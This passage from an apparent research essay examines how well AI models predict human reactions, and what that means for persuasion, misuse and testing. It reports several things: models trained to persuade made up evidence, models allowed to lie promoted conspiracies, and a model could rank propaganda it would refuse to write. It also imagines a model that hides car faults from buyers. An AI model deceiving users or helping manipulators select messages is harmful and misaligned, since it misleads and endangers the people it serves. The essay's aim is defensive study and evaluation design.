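Better prediction of people's reactions can make a model more persuasive, but it is less clear that the predictor worked by understanding individuals. Giving models information about the user, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be persuasive. The predictor also favoured replies with more factual claims, about 1.15 more per conversation on the open models. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the predictor's 2.32-point gain, so its gain probably had other sources too. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

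Later work also suggests that the volume of information matters to persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. After practising against the AI, the experts could match it, but only when it had to reply at human speed and length.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates persuasion from understanding more directly. In its game, a persuader reveals some facts and withholds others to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies. The right facts depend on what the target knows and values. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, and the persuader had to ask about its values, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 6% of games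 and people in 29%. When the game displayed the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded in 65% and people in 22%. With human targets playing the same role, o3 succeeded in 51% even when it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though that gap could be chance in a sample of 87 games. A model that is poor at working out what a target thinks can evidently still persuade people by other means. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because of weak planning or an unhelpful conversation partner.

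Nobody has yet raised a model's general accuracy about people and measured whether it became more persuasive. The predictor in the British experiments learned to predict reactions to political arguments, a much narrower task than predicting choices in psychology experiments. Models without such training are unreliable even at the narrower task. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two of four models overestimated how much people would change their beliefs and two underestimated it. Giving the models people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently help.

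A more accurate simulator could still help somebody choose a strategy. *DiPS* (2026) tested ways of persuading residents to evacuate in an emergency. A personalised method did poorly with simulated residents but well with real people, so an operator who trusted the simulator might have rejected it. A more accurate simulator would have helped the operator choose the better method, but it would also help a fraudster choose how to persuade victims.

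### Misuse without writing a word

The clearest risk is that a model could select harmful messages it would refuse to write. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. In a commentary on the study, the economist Bickley reports that the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A propagandist could give a model a hundred existing posts and ask which would work best. Bickley therefore argues that safeguards should cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

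That risk exists even without a fidelity target, because GPT-4 acquired the ability with no known training for it. Not measuring the ability would only leave the developer unaware of it. But a target that pushes developers to improve prediction could make the risk worse, so the reply has to include limits on use.

Such limits can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could move belief in either direction. When the prompt told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But an accuracy rule wouldn't stop a model from ranking someone else's lies, because the ranking itself may be accurate.

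*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to shift a listener's beliefs used more dishonest strategies, such as making up evidence. A fidelity target instead rewards the model for correctly predicting what the listener will believe, whether or not that belief changes. Developers should therefore keep this prediction out of any reward for influencing people.

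Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in practice, even though every political campaign has access to these models. This lowers the estimate of present harm, but covert persuasion would be hard to detect. Moving fidelity into a separate simulator doesn't remove the problem. *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) presents a model fine-tuned to predict individuals' strategic choices. Anyone with access to such a model and a profile of their opponent could rehearse against it, so a simulator needs its own access rules.

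### Values, costs and harmful imitation

Choosing a reference population is a value judgement, and a fidelity score could hide that judgement. This objection is strongest for default answers, where the question doesn't name a population as a question about American nurses or private car sellers does. Even when the question names one, the developer chooses which questions and groups to test, and errors about untested groups will go unnoticed. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted white and Republican samples somewhat better than others. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report the population, how they sampled it, the size of each subgroup and the uncertainty. Reporting these details lets others object to the choice of population, though it doesn't make that choice neutral.

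Cost is a constraint on testing descriptive fidelity. Public benchmarks such as *SIMBENCH* and Psych-201 make a first test cheap, but developers may later train models on them, so a lasting test needs new human data. Measuring a 60% share to within 3 points takes about 1,000 respondents, so measuring ten groups equally well would take 10,000 for each round of questions. A large developer can afford this, but a small one might have to rely on a shared test that an independent body keeps private.

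A fidelity score could also reward harmful imitation, such as hiding faults in a used car as often as private sellers do. The developer can guard against this by scoring only forecasts and clearly labelled simulations, never the model's own conduct. Practice at simulating liars might still affect how the model behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat the conduct tests after any such training. Treating fidelity as a minimum standard also helps, because a model that has met it gets no further reward for imitating more accurately.

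### What a separate target would require

The scheme below combines these arguments, and none of the researchers cited here proposes it as a whole. It tests the four kinds of descriptive accuracy separately and requires each only where users depend on it.

| Kind of accuracy | How to elicit it | What to compare it with | Which models need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual calibration | Confidence in words, plus repeated answers if software relies on them | An answer key | All assistants |
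| Stated estimates | A request for percentages | A recent survey of the named population | All assistants |
| Individual prediction | A stated probability for the person's next choice, given their history | Choices by people outside the training data | Simulators, and assistants that advise on dealing with others |
| Population matching | Many complete answers given in the role of group members | The same survey, group by group | Simulators only |

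Token probabilities are left out because users of an assistant never see them, though they remain useful for comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Default behaviour is left out because the developer has to justify it on other grounds.

A simulator should also pass Wu and Bodhwani's proposed check for steerability, which is that naming a group should bring the model's answers closer to that group's real ones. If 70% of a group say yes and the model goes from 60% to 95% when the prompt names the group, it has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 10 points to 25. The check should include questions on which groups barely differ, to catch models that invent differences.

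A model can match people's answers without being able to predict what would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title. According to Bickley, for example, GPT-4's forecasts ranked treatments well but put their effects at about twice the real size. Tests of a model's stated estimates should therefore include some questions about how answers shift after a message, a price change or a new rule.

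The acceptable loss needs a reference point. One option is the share of predictive skill that survives post-training:

skill kept = (L₀ − L_post) / (L₀ − L_base)

where L₀ is the log loss of a simple baseline and the other two are the losses of the post-trained and base models. With losses of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.60 respectively, the model has kept 0.07/0.09, or 78%. A developer might require 90% overall and 80% for the worst-served group, and count a result as a pass only if sampling error can't explain it. For stated estimates, which base models often handle badly, the previous release is a better reference. The simple baseline should be a serious one. In *Statistical realism*, a linear regression on demographic facts missed individuals' answers to climate questions by 22.96 points out of 100 on average, compared with 24.25 for the best language model. The regression had learned from other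 participants in the same experiments, and the models had not.

For advice, the decision can set the limit on acceptable error. The user who is dividing $100 with a resentful former partner would earn $45 on average from an even split. Offering $40 keeps $60, so it looks better only if the model puts the chance of acceptance above 75% (45/60). The true chance is 60%, so an overestimate of up to 15 points does no harm, but a larger one costs the user money. Offering $20 looks better only if the model puts the chance of acceptance above 56%, and the true chance is 10%, so a much larger overestimate would do no harm. How much error is acceptable therefore depends on the question.

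### Two imagined models

We can now apply the scheme to the two models with equal averages. One is agreeable but wrong about people, and the other is accurate but behaves badly. All the figures and pass marks are invented.

| Test | Agreeable model | Shrewd model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses a known fault when selling a car | 99% | 50% | 98% |
| Share of answers that are right when it says 90% | 89% | 91% | 85–95% |
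| Estimate of how many sellers hide faults (truth: 60%) | 10% | 58% | 55–65% |
| Skill kept at predicting individuals | 20% | 95% | 90% |

The agreeable model is well calibrated on facts, so a developer who added only the column that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose would miss that it forecasts people's behavior poorly. It can safely draft letters and explain tax rules, but it shouldn't tell anyone how a seller or a business partner is likely to act. Until training on human data corrects this, the developer could pass such questions to another model or have the assistant say that its forecasts of people are poor. Someone who holds that fidelity is part of alignment would call the model partly misaligned, and in Binz and colleagues' terms it would be less capable, but the repair is the same under either description.

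The shrewd model passes every descriptive test but should not become a public assistant, because its accuracy doesn't make up for deceiving half its buyers. Its skill makes the deception more dangerous, since it can predict which buyers won't check. The developer might keep it as a simulator for approved researchers or retrain how it behaves. After retraining, the developer would need to run the descriptive tests again, because a model that learns to disclose every fault may also start to predict that other sellers will do the same.
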